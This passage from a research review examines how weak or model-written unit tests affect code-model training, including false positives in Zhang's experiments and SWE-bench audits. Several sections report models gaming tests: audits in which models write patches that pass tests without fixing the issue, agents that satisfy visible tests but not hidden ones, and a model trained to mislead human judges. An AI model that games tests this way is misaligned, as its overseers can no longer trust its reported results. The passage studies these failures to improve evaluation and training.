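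But training didn't improve the models much either. Scores rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval, or about two points over all 292 problems. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain, so the experiment doesn't rule out losing a substantial share of it.

The original tests inflated the reward. In the runs that used them, 58.8% of the programs written during training passed, compared with 50.4% in the runs that used the extra tests, a difference of 8.37 points. Judged by training reward alone, the models trained with the weaker tests would have looked clearly better.

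The check before training predicted where the false positives would occur. The correlation between a task's leakiness and its share of false positives among rewarded programs was 0.80, and it barely changed when Zhang controlled for difficulty. On the 77 training tasks with measurable leakiness, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Repairing the tests of only 18 tasks would remove about half of the false positives.

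Sixteen programs are too few to rule out false positives on a task, though. Programs written during training revealed false positives on 74 tasks where the check had found none. The check had typically found 14 programs that passed the original tests on each of those tasks. If one in ten passing programs has a bug, there is a 23% chance that none of the 14 will have one.

### How many of the false positives were real bugs

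A program that passes the original tests but fails MBPP+ may still be correct, because the extra tests have faults too. In one task, the program must find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution has a bug, so the expected output for "Aaa" is 0 instead of 1. This bug makes a correct program fail 48 of the task's 102 extra tests. Another task requires a whole number as input, but three of its extra tests supply decimals.

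Zhang therefore classified all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the first model using written rules. Of these, 1,342 contained real bugs (47.57%, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%). The others failed because of wrong or invalid tests, unclear task descriptions or time limits. The share of real bugs was 68.84% under an earlier version of the rules, but fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests.

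The share of real bugs also depends on how we average. Real bugs made up slightly less than half of the total, but a few tasks with faulty extra tests supplied many of the programs. For example, all 97 programs from the task with decimal inputs failed because of faulty tests. If every task counts equally, the share of real bugs is about 81%, so on a typical task with false positives, most of those programs had real bugs.

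Zhang repeated the experiment with two other model families and preregistered the criteria for a successful replication. The results from the DeepSeek model would determine whether the replication had succeeded.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Llama 3.2 1B | Preregistered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between leakiness and rewarded false positives | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 | Yes |
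| Extra share of false positives on leaky training tasks (points) | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 | Yes |
| Real bugs among false positives | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% | Only a 10% minimum, for the replications |
| Lead of the models trained on extra tests, on leaky held-out tasks (points) | +1.60 | −1.39 | Positive but too uncertain | No |

The DeepSeek model met all three replication criteria. The average loss from weaker tests stayed within the 1.5-point margin for every family, although the interval for the Llama model extended beyond that margin when Zhang analyzed the MBPP tasks alone.

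The last row is the most relevant to lasting harm. With the weaker tests, the Qwen model seemed to do worse on held-out tasks of the leaky kind but no worse on clean ones. However, five tasks accounted for 60% of that difference, and the DeepSeek result was in the opposite direction. Zhang treats the finding as exploratory and doesn't claim that the weaker tests caused the loss.

### Selecting old bugs or learning new ones

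Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected bugs the models already had, and that training did not teach new ones. If the students had been learning to exploit the tests, false positives should have become more common. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change well within the noise. They also held steady in the Llama model and declined in the DeepSeek one.

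Weak tests often let the students earn reward for incorrect programs. In 12% to 14% of the GRPO groups in which any program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed the extra tests. On tasks where every passing program from the untrained model had been a false positive, only 15% of the groups with mixed results contained a correct program that could compete with the false positives.

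In a preregistered follow-up, Zhang trained new copies of the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, with three seeds for each set of tests. The share of groups in which only false positives passed did not grow in either family. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, but the Llama runs would have missed a rise of four points about 63% of the time.

Zhang also looked for the bugs in the untrained models. On each of eleven tasks, one wrong output had repeatedly earned rewards during training. Zhang sampled new programs from the three untrained models and kept the false positives. On nine of the eleven tasks, the wrong output was at least as common among these false positives as among those from the trained models. Other ways of counting give seven or ten tasks instead of nine.

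This comparison is weaker than it looks. On at least four of the eleven tasks, Zhang's audit had found that most of the failures came from faulty or ambiguous tests, or from correct programs that ran too slowly, so the untrained models' "wrong" output on those tasks often contained no bug. The comparison also covers only programs that were already false positives, so it shows that the kind of mistake stayed the same but not how often the models made it.

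The variety of the students' wrong programs is further evidence. On the task with the largest recurring source of false positives, all 55 programs with real bugs were different. But programs with different text can contain the same bug, as two versions of `sorted(xs)[-2]` with different variable names would.

The biggest limit on Zhang's conclusion may be that each task came up only a few times. The paper's reward counts imply that each 400-step run produced 6,400 programs, with two tasks per step and eight programs per task. Each of the 250 tasks therefore came up only about three times, or about six times in the longer runs. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment with random errors, each problem came up about 33 times. A persistent error does damage because it is rewarded every time its task comes up, so three visits give it little chance to spread through the student's programs for that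 task. The flat share of false positives is evidence about short training, but we can't extend it to long training.

The models also had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were short. Zhang is the sole author, and language models wrote much of the code and text, although Zhang made the final classifications and plans to release the records behind them. The most important limitation for this report is that no weak model wrote the original tests. They cover few inputs, but they don't reflect a supervisor's misreading of the task. The experiment also wasn't designed to study tests that expect the wrong output, which would penalize correct programs.

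### Bugs copied from programs

Zhang's student models wrote every program they trained on, so any bug in those programs was their own and one that the tests had failed to catch. A student that imitates a supervisor's programs can also copy bugs it would never have written. Better tests would keep both kinds of bug out of the training data, but having the student write its own programs would keep out only the copied ones.

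The cleanest evidence on copying comes from *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which gave teacher models a known error and measured how much of it reached their students. In the main task, a model had to score eight items and list the scores. The researchers fine-tuned each teacher on examples in which a fifth of the lists stopped after seven items. The students almost never made this error on their own.

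They then trained the students in three ways. One was ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs. The other two were forms of on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the output and the teacher's probabilities guide the updates. The forward version trains the student toward a token the teacher would choose at each point, while the reverse version grades the token the student chose. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model made each error. Two of the errors are in SQL, a language for querying databases.

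| Error | Teacher | Student before | Fine-tuned on teacher's outputs | Forward version | Reverse version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List ends early (Qwen3-1.7B) | 19.4 | 0 | 19.8 | 13.4 | under 0.05 |
| List ends early (Olmo-3-7B) | 20.8 | 0 | 20.0 | 23.4 | 0 |
| Extra text after an SQL query | 14.4 | 0.1 | not reported | 25.2 | 0 |
| The same, with a student that already made the error | 14.4 | 2.6 | not reported | 14.2 | 8.8 |
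| Wrong limit on the number of SQL results | 12.9 | 0 | not reported | 13.5 | 0 |

Students that imitated the teacher's outputs learned to make the error about as often as the teacher did, but those trained with the reverse version rarely made it unless they already did before training.

The reason is that the reverse version's updates shrink with the student's own probability of making the error. A shortage of sampled errors doesn't explain the result, because a variant that scored every possible token at each point also transferred almost none of the error in the same training time. When the researchers enlarged only the updates at the point where the list could end early, the error did transfer. Let p be the student's probability of making the error at a given point and q the teacher's. If we consider that choice alone, the log-odds of the error change at these rates:

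$$\text{forward: } 2\eta(q-p) \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } 2\eta\,p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{q}{1-q}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

where η is the learning rate. With q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, the forward rate is about 0.4η and the reverse rate about 0.008η, fifty times smaller. Both stop only when p = q, so the reverse version delays the error without preventing it. When the researchers trained the Qwen3 student five times as long, three of eight runs acquired the error. They also note that the formula predicts the direction of the change and where it ends better than its speed.

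In reinforcement learning from tests, a rare bug also gets little reinforcement on average, because a test can reward only the programs that the student writes. This gives a theoretical reason for Zhang's conclusion that weak tests select existing bugs. But selection can make a bug common even if it starts out so rare that we would probably never notice it. Qwen3 students that made the list error in 0.11% of their outputs reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps of the reverse version.

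A standard evaluation might still miss the bug, because a model that makes an error 20% of the time may never show it if we always take the most likely output. This happened with the Qwen3 students, and Li, Jiang and colleagues recommend also checking randomly sampled outputs. The problem is worse when most of the training programs share a bug. If 24 of 30 surviving programs use `sorted(xs)[-2]`, a student that copies those proportions will usually write the bug even in its most likely output.

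In *ErrOPD*, all the teachers were larger than their students, no tests filtered the teachers' outputs, and the errors were artificial. A stronger student might avoid a weak supervisor's natural mistakes because it can already write the correct code, or it might copy them just as closely.

### Buggy and insecure code in training data

Evidence from ordinary training data is less controlled but involves real bugs. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) used 16,899 one-statement bugs from open-source Java projects, each with its fix. They searched a large public code collection to estimate whether models trained on it had seen each bug, its fix, both or neither, and then had the models complete the code.

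The models reproduced the buggy line far more often than the fix, and the difference was larger when only the buggy version was in the training data. Having only the fix in the data helped very little. This fits the idea that models copy bugs, but projects whose bugs appear in the data without their fixes may differ in other ways. Neither version was present for 67% of the bug-fix pairs, so much of the models' buggy code probably came from general patterns they had learned or from the surrounding code. People wrote these bugs, so the study doesn't involve a weaker model.

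Experiments with deliberately insecure code show more directly that models learn flaws from their training data. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (2024), a review of research on code security, describes attacks in which researchers added insecure examples to the training data of code-completion models. The models then suggested insecure code more often, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. A student could likewise learn a supervisor's bug without scoring lower on a benchmark that rarely triggers it.

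Wrong programs can also be useful training data. *OpenCodeReasoning* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on solutions from a larger teacher, sorted by whether they passed the tests:

| Training solutions | Number | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.59 |
| Correct only | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.34 |
| Incorrect only | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.53 |

The student scored higher when trained on incorrect solutions than on the same number of correct ones. The incorrect solutions covered harder problems, and much of the reasoning in them may have been sound. So a student can learn something useful from a program without inheriting enough of its bugs to lower the score, though the scores don't show whether it inherited any.

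*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) fine-tuned models to produce more varied solutions, with and without removing the programs that failed tests. Filtering out these programs improved pass@1 on all three benchmarks but made little difference when the models had many attempts. This suggests that wrong examples mainly made the models less reliable, though filtering also changed which tasks they trained on and for how long.

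### Which kinds of bug are likely to survive

Even weak tests catch crashes and careless slips more easily than misreadings of the task, so training on test results should also remove the slips more easily.

*Agnostics* (2025) gives some support for this. It used test results to train Qwen3 4B to write OCaml, a less common programming language, and had Claude Sonnet 4 classify the bugs in its programs before and after. The share of programs with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%, but the share with logic flaws rose from 18% to 25%. Some of those logic flaws may have been there before training and gone unnoticed, because it is hard to judge the logic of a program full of syntax errors. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes a similar shift from low-level errors toward logical ones as models become stronger.

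Students may copy a teacher's logical errors more than its minor slips. In *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?* (2024), student models saw a teacher's worked solution to one programming problem before attempting similar ones. They generally followed the teacher's logical errors, but their slips, such as missing imports, did not come from the teacher. They were less likely to follow the teacher's logic when the two models came from different families. The students only read the solution in their prompt, so fine-tuning on it could have a different effect.

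Theory also suggests that students copy errors selectively. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the parts of a supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly predicts trouble from errors that depend on features the weak model lacks and the strong one has. Both results are for simplified models trained on a supervisor's labels. If the idea carries over to code, "count repeated numbers separately" is a more worrying error than a supervisor's scattered typing mistakes, because it is a simple rule that a student can learn and apply consistently.

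These results all suggest that the bugs most likely to reach the student are misreadings of the task that tests written by weaker models are most likely to miss.

### Comparing the models bug by bug

No published study appears to have compared, bug by bug, a weaker supervisor's code with that of the stronger model it trained. Goel and colleagues made a similar comparison for language classification, checking which of the supervisor's right and wrong answers the student repeated. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared a 32B coding agent with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the student had learned all of the teacher's types of action. But the paper compared actions and success rates rather than bugs, and the teacher was the stronger model.

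*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026), a theoretical analysis, tracks the distances between teacher and truth, student and teacher, and student and truth. For code, researchers could make the same three comparisons using the outputs of a correct program, the supervisor's programs and the student's programs. They would run all the programs on many inputs and group the wrong ones that behave alike. They could then measure how common each of the supervisor's bugs is in the student's programs before and after training, using tasks the student hasn't practised.

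To separate copied bugs from permitted ones, they could fine-tune three copies of the student. Suppose the weak-written tests never include a repeated maximum, and the copies then make the repeated-maximum mistake on new tasks at these rates:

| Training programs | Rate of the bug |
|---|---|
| The student's own, filtered by trusted tests | 5% |
| The student's own, filtered by weak-written tests | 20% |
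| The supervisor's, filtered by the same weak-written tests | 60% |

The weak tests then account for 15 points, since the first two copies differ only in the filter. The supervisor's programs account for another 40. The second comparison would be fair only if the bug were equally common in both sets of training programs. Otherwise the student might copy more from the supervisor because it saw the bug more often. Each kind of training would also need several runs, because two copies of a model can end up with different bugs even after the same training.

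The measurement before training would need the most programs. In *ErrOPD*, an error rate of 0.11% was enough for the reverse version to amplify the error. To have a 95% chance of seeing a bug that rare at least once, researchers would need about 2,700 programs for the task, compared with the 16 in Zhang's check. With fewer, they could easily mistake a rare bug the student already had for one it learned from its supervisor.

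## What happens with stronger students and longer programs?

In Zhang's experiments, the share of false positives among rewarded programs never grew, but the students had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks needed only short functions. This result might not hold for a stronger student. A stronger student writes fewer wrong programs, so fewer can pass weak tests. But its remaining mistakes may be subtler, and weak tests may miss a larger share of them.

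The purity formula from the first view shows how these effects trade off. Assume for now that the tests never reject a correct program:

| Student's programs that are correct | Wrong programs that pass | Rewarded programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 9% |
| 50%, on harder problems | 30% | 23% |

When the share of correct programs rises from 50% to 90%, the odds that a program is wrong fall ninefold. The tests would have to miss nine times as large a share of the wrong programs to cancel that improvement. So on a fixed set of problems, a stronger student should earn fewer mistaken rewards. But developers have a reason to change the problems, because GRPO gives no training signal when every program passes. If they move the student to problems that it solves only half the time, its greater ability no longer reduces mistaken rewards, and nothing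 offsets any increase in missed bugs.

Tests that reject correct programs also matter more as the student improves. Suppose the tests fail 20% of correct programs and pass 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of the student's programs are correct, about 9% of the failing programs are correct. If 90% are correct, the figure is 67%, so most of the programs that training discourages are correct. This does the most harm when the tests' errors are persistent.

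### A ceiling on resampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, compared how often models of different ability write programs that pass tests but are wrong. They studied resampling, in which a model keeps writing programs until one passes, and did no training. A program passed if it met the original HumanEval or MBPP tests, and it counted as correct if it also met the larger HumanEval+ or MBPP+ suite.

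Resampling gives a model more chances to pass the tests, but it doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct. Suppose a weak model solves a task in 30% of attempts, and 20% of its wrong programs pass. Its passing programs are then correct 68% of the time, whether it needed one attempt or a thousand. If a stronger model solves the task 75% of the time on its first attempt, the weak model can't match it no matter how many times it resamples. Stroebl and colleagues found that this limit kept some models from ever matching a single attempt by GPT-4o.

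Across a whole benchmark, extra attempts can lower the quality of the accepted programs. Suppose a model solves an easy task 90% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time, and the tests pass 10% of wrong programs on both. After one attempt at each, about a tenth of the accepted programs are wrong on average. After up to twenty attempts at each, about 40% are wrong, because the model now usually gets a program accepted on the hard task, and that program is usually wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the value of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared.

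They also found that a larger share of weaker models' passing programs were wrong. This is consistent with a stronger student earning fewer mistaken rewards, but it doesn't show that tests catch a strong model's bugs more easily, because the share also depends on how many wrong programs the model writes. If a model is right 90% of the time and half of its wrong programs pass, only about 5% of its passing programs are wrong. The share for the weak model above is 32%, even though the tests catch far more of its bugs.

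People wrote the original tests, and Stroebl and colleagues left model-written tests for later work. They also suggested that weak models with imperfect tests can't produce data good enough to train a competitive reasoning model, which would count against the first view. They didn't test this, and the ceiling on resampling need not apply to a student, since Burns and colleagues' students often became more accurate than the labels they trained on.

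### Whether a stronger model's errors are harder to detect

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated how many errors a model makes from how easy those errors are to detect. They had GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters both solve problems and judge the solutions. Each judge reasoned in writing about a solution, then called it correct or incorrect. Where possible, the researchers gave each judge four correct and four incorrect solutions from each model for each problem, so strong models didn't look better just because they made fewer errors.

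The judges caught substantially fewer of the errors made by stronger models. Harder problems don't seem to be the reason, because difficulty had no consistent effect on how many errors the judges caught. However, the judges recognized correct solutions less often on hard problems. If the same happens with tests, moving a stronger student to harder problems would raise both the false-positive and false-negative rates.

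A weak model benefits from the same pattern when its solutions are filtered. With GPT-4o as the judge, filtering reduced the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B by 75.7%. Bansal and colleagues had earlier compared these two models as sources of training solutions. A weak supervisor makes more mistakes than a strong one, but a good filter also removes more of them.

Zhou and colleagues' problems covered mathematics, factual knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language, but not programming, and they used no unit tests. A unit test checks only a program's output, so fluent reasoning that might persuade a judge doesn't affect the result. A strong model's bug is harder for unit tests to catch only if it affects fewer inputs, or inputs that the test writer is unlikely to choose. This is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues didn't measure it.

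### Rewards from two simple tests

In an older experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7B code model against a weak check meant to imitate the judgements of people with little time (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). People checking programs in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for an APPS problem. The simplest tests were those that the most programs from the untrained model passed. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

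Ten engineering and computer science students then judged programs the model wrote before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Their approval rate rose by 14.3 points after training, but the share of correct programs barely changed. The judges' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems the model failed both before and after training, their approval rate for its wrong programs rose by 18.3 points.

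The trained model made fewer of the common errors that people check for, as we would expect if its remaining errors had become subtler. But the reward was unusually weak because Wen and colleagues deliberately chose the tests that were easiest to pass, though the expected outputs were correct. They also trained only one code model, so we can't tell whether a stronger one would have learned more from the same tests or become even harder to judge.

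### Programs of thousands of lines

The reference solutions in HumanEval and MBPP are at most about 50 lines long. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 much larger tasks to coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs as they work. The tasks range from a program that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel, and their reference programs have between 1,500 and 110,000 lines.

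Each task had visible tests, which the agent could run as often as it liked, and hidden tests. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests checked them in combination. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows, while a hidden test might require both in one query. The written specification required such combinations, and the reference program passed both sets of tests.

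Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between the shares of visible and hidden tests that a program passed. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines. On tasks over 25,000 lines it was 100 points, because a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it doesn't reliably predict the gap on any single task.

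Longer programs have more parts that can interfere with each other. Ten features make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so tests of single features cover less and less of what can go wrong. But some of the growth in the gap may come from having fewer tests per line, because the number of visible tests stayed nearly the same as the programs grew. The shortest group had one visible test for about every 96 lines of reference code, and the longest had one for about every 840. A weak model writing the tests would have the same problem unless it wrote many more of them for longer programs.

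On a fixed set of tasks and tests, stronger models, as ranked by a general multiple-choice exam, had smaller gaps, though never zero. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap, and in some settings they widened it.

Capable models sometimes satisfy tests without solving the task. Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of this, but an honest mistake in connecting two features would also produce a gap. They also didn't train any models. The agents only revised their programs in response to the visible tests, so the result doesn't show what a model would learn from being rewarded for passing them.

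### Tests that accept wrong patches

Much of the research on existing software projects uses tasks like those in SWE-bench. An agent receives a problem report (an issue) and the project's code, and writes a change to the code (a patch). The benchmark then runs the tests that came with the developers' own fix. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 such tasks that engineers have screened.

Automatic repair tools had trouble with weak tests before language models were used for repair. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Long and Rinard in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Searching more possible patches could reduce the number of correct repairs, because a tool that accepts an early passing patch may stop before it reaches the correct one.

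In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked language models to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the issue. Rajan then ran the passing patches alongside the developers' fix to find differences in behaviour. A patch that behaves differently may still be a valid fix, so the last column counts only differences on inputs that the issue describes.

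| Model that wrote the patches | Tasks accepting a patch that behaves differently | Tasks where it differs on an input from the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing any of the developers' fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

An earlier version of the audit reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4, and Zhang cites figures from that version. Rajan lowered the rate after finding that three of the 14 flagged tasks had accepted only the correct fix. In R2E-Gym, a collection built for training, two to four of 16 tasks accepted a wrong patch.

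With the same tests and instructions, the stronger model found wrong patches for more than twice as many tasks as the weaker one. So tests that seem adequate for one model may fail to catch a better model's wrong patches. But the models were looking for wrong patches on purpose, and a student trying to fix the issue may rarely write one.

On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, 9 of 112 tasks accepted a wrong patch under deliberate attack. Rajan also checked patches from ordinary attempts. Language models reviewed 1,344 passing patches from five of the highest-scoring models and judged only 12 (0.9%) to be wrong, which Rajan calls a lower bound. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark, but it used different models, attempts and rules for what counts as wrong. These estimates are so far apart that we don't know how often a strong model's passing patches are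 wrong.

SWE-agent-LM-32B is an example of filtered fine-tuning on whole software projects. It was trained on 5,016 recorded attempts, each kept because its patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 patches that differed in text from the reference fix, and 19.4% behaved differently on a case that the issue described. A language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes and the other differences to be harmless or unclear. Two reviews agreed that 6.4% were wrong, and at least one of them flagged 10.5%. No person checked these verdicts. If the checks missed few bugs, at least 89% of the data would be correct even by the higher count.

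These audits don't measure how much the wrong patches affected the trained model. Measuring that would require retraining the model without those patches. Rajan makes no claim about training, but mentions Arctic-SWE, a project that strengthened the tests in three training collections and reports gains.

Model-written tests may also be less reliable for large projects than for contest problems. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests to block known wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests that ran properly also failed on the developers' fix. Some used a wrong import path, and one expected the opposite of a function's documented behaviour. Model-written tests helped Kimi-Dev choose among its own patches, but that model had been trained to write tests using known fixes.

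### Tests that reject correct patches

The best-known audits of these benchmarks mostly found the opposite error, in which tests reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch doesn't need. In one case, the tests imported a function by a name that the issue never mentioned, so a correct patch failed if it used any other name. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

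We can't apply the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, which is where we would expect to find tests that reject correct code. The audit found faults in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. Studying failures also doesn't show how many wrong patches pass. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the fix or details of the description for some tasks, so some of their success came from having seen the answers.

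OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Many of the faults again make correct patches fail, because tests are too strict or requirements are missing. OpenAI's automated review, with a final human check, found that tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks. The engineers put that figure at 9.4%.

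Fixing tests that reject correct patches can still leave tests that accept wrong ones. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a corrected set of 642 tasks, which took 23 engineers 404 hours to produce. Claude Opus 5 now passes the tests for 99.4% of them, so few of the tasks can have tests that are impossible for a correct patch to pass. But Rajan sampled 100 of the repaired tasks and found 23 whose tests still accepted a wrong patch, so we can't infer from the model's score how many of its patches are correct.

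Stricter tests can also reject valid patches. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes a strengthened test suite that rejected 19.71% of patches that had previously passed and lowered the top score from 78.80% to 62.20%. Some of the rejected patches may have been valid. In one study that Wu and colleagues discuss, 45 of 177 patches judged correct used different code from the developers' patches, and some changed a different part of the program. A test based too closely on the developers' fix would reject patches like these.

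On a benchmark, rejecting a correct patch understates a model's ability, and accepting a wrong one overstates it. In training, both errors can also affect what the model learns. The audits show where that could happen, but not how much harm it would do.

### One test writer and a range of students

To measure the effect of student ability, researchers could keep one weak test writer fixed and use its tests to train several students, ranging from weaker than the test writer to much stronger. They would train a second copy of each student on trusted tests for the same problems, then score both copies on trusted tests that neither had trained on. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, already separates the tests that agents can use from stricter hidden checks.

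These invented scores show two possible results:

| Student before training | Trained on trusted tests | Trained on weak-written tests, if the harm shrinks | Trained on weak-written tests, if the harm grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 39% | 43% |
| 50% | 62% | 59% | 57% |
| 70% | 78% | 77% | 70% |

If the harm from tests written by weaker models shrinks as students get stronger, those tests might lower the weakest student's score by six points and the strongest student's by only one. If the harm grows, they might lower the weakest student's score by two points and the strongest student's by eight, erasing its entire gain from training. Researchers should compare the share of the gain lost as well as the points lost, because a strong student has less room to improve.

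The researchers could learn part of the answer without training anything. Each student would write programs for the same problems, and the researchers would run them on both the trusted tests and the tests written by weaker models. If a larger share of the stronger students' wrong programs passed the weaker models' tests, those students' bugs would be harder to catch. The researchers should also repeat the comparison on problems that each student solves about half the time, since a strong student would probably train on harder problems.

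A third copy of each student could train on the weak model's test inputs, with expected outputs from a trusted program. Any improvement over tests written entirely by the weak model would come from correcting the outputs. Any remaining loss would come from bugs that the inputs failed to expose. This distinction matters for strong students because tests with wrong expected outputs could reject many of their correct programs.

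*The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that no single type of reward is enough for coding agents, and that developers must keep rebuilding their checks as the models improve. Researchers could test the second claim by training another set of students with a test writer that they update during training. If a fixed test writer worked just as well for the strongest students, updating it would be unnecessary, at least on the problems used in the experiment.

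Testing the effect of program length would require a separate experiment that holds the student and test writer fixed while task size increases. Researchers would run it once with the same number of tests for every task and once with the number growing in proportion to the code. If the gap between scores on the weak-written and hidden tests still widened in the second run, the cause would be something about long programs themselves, such as the growing number of ways their parts can interact.
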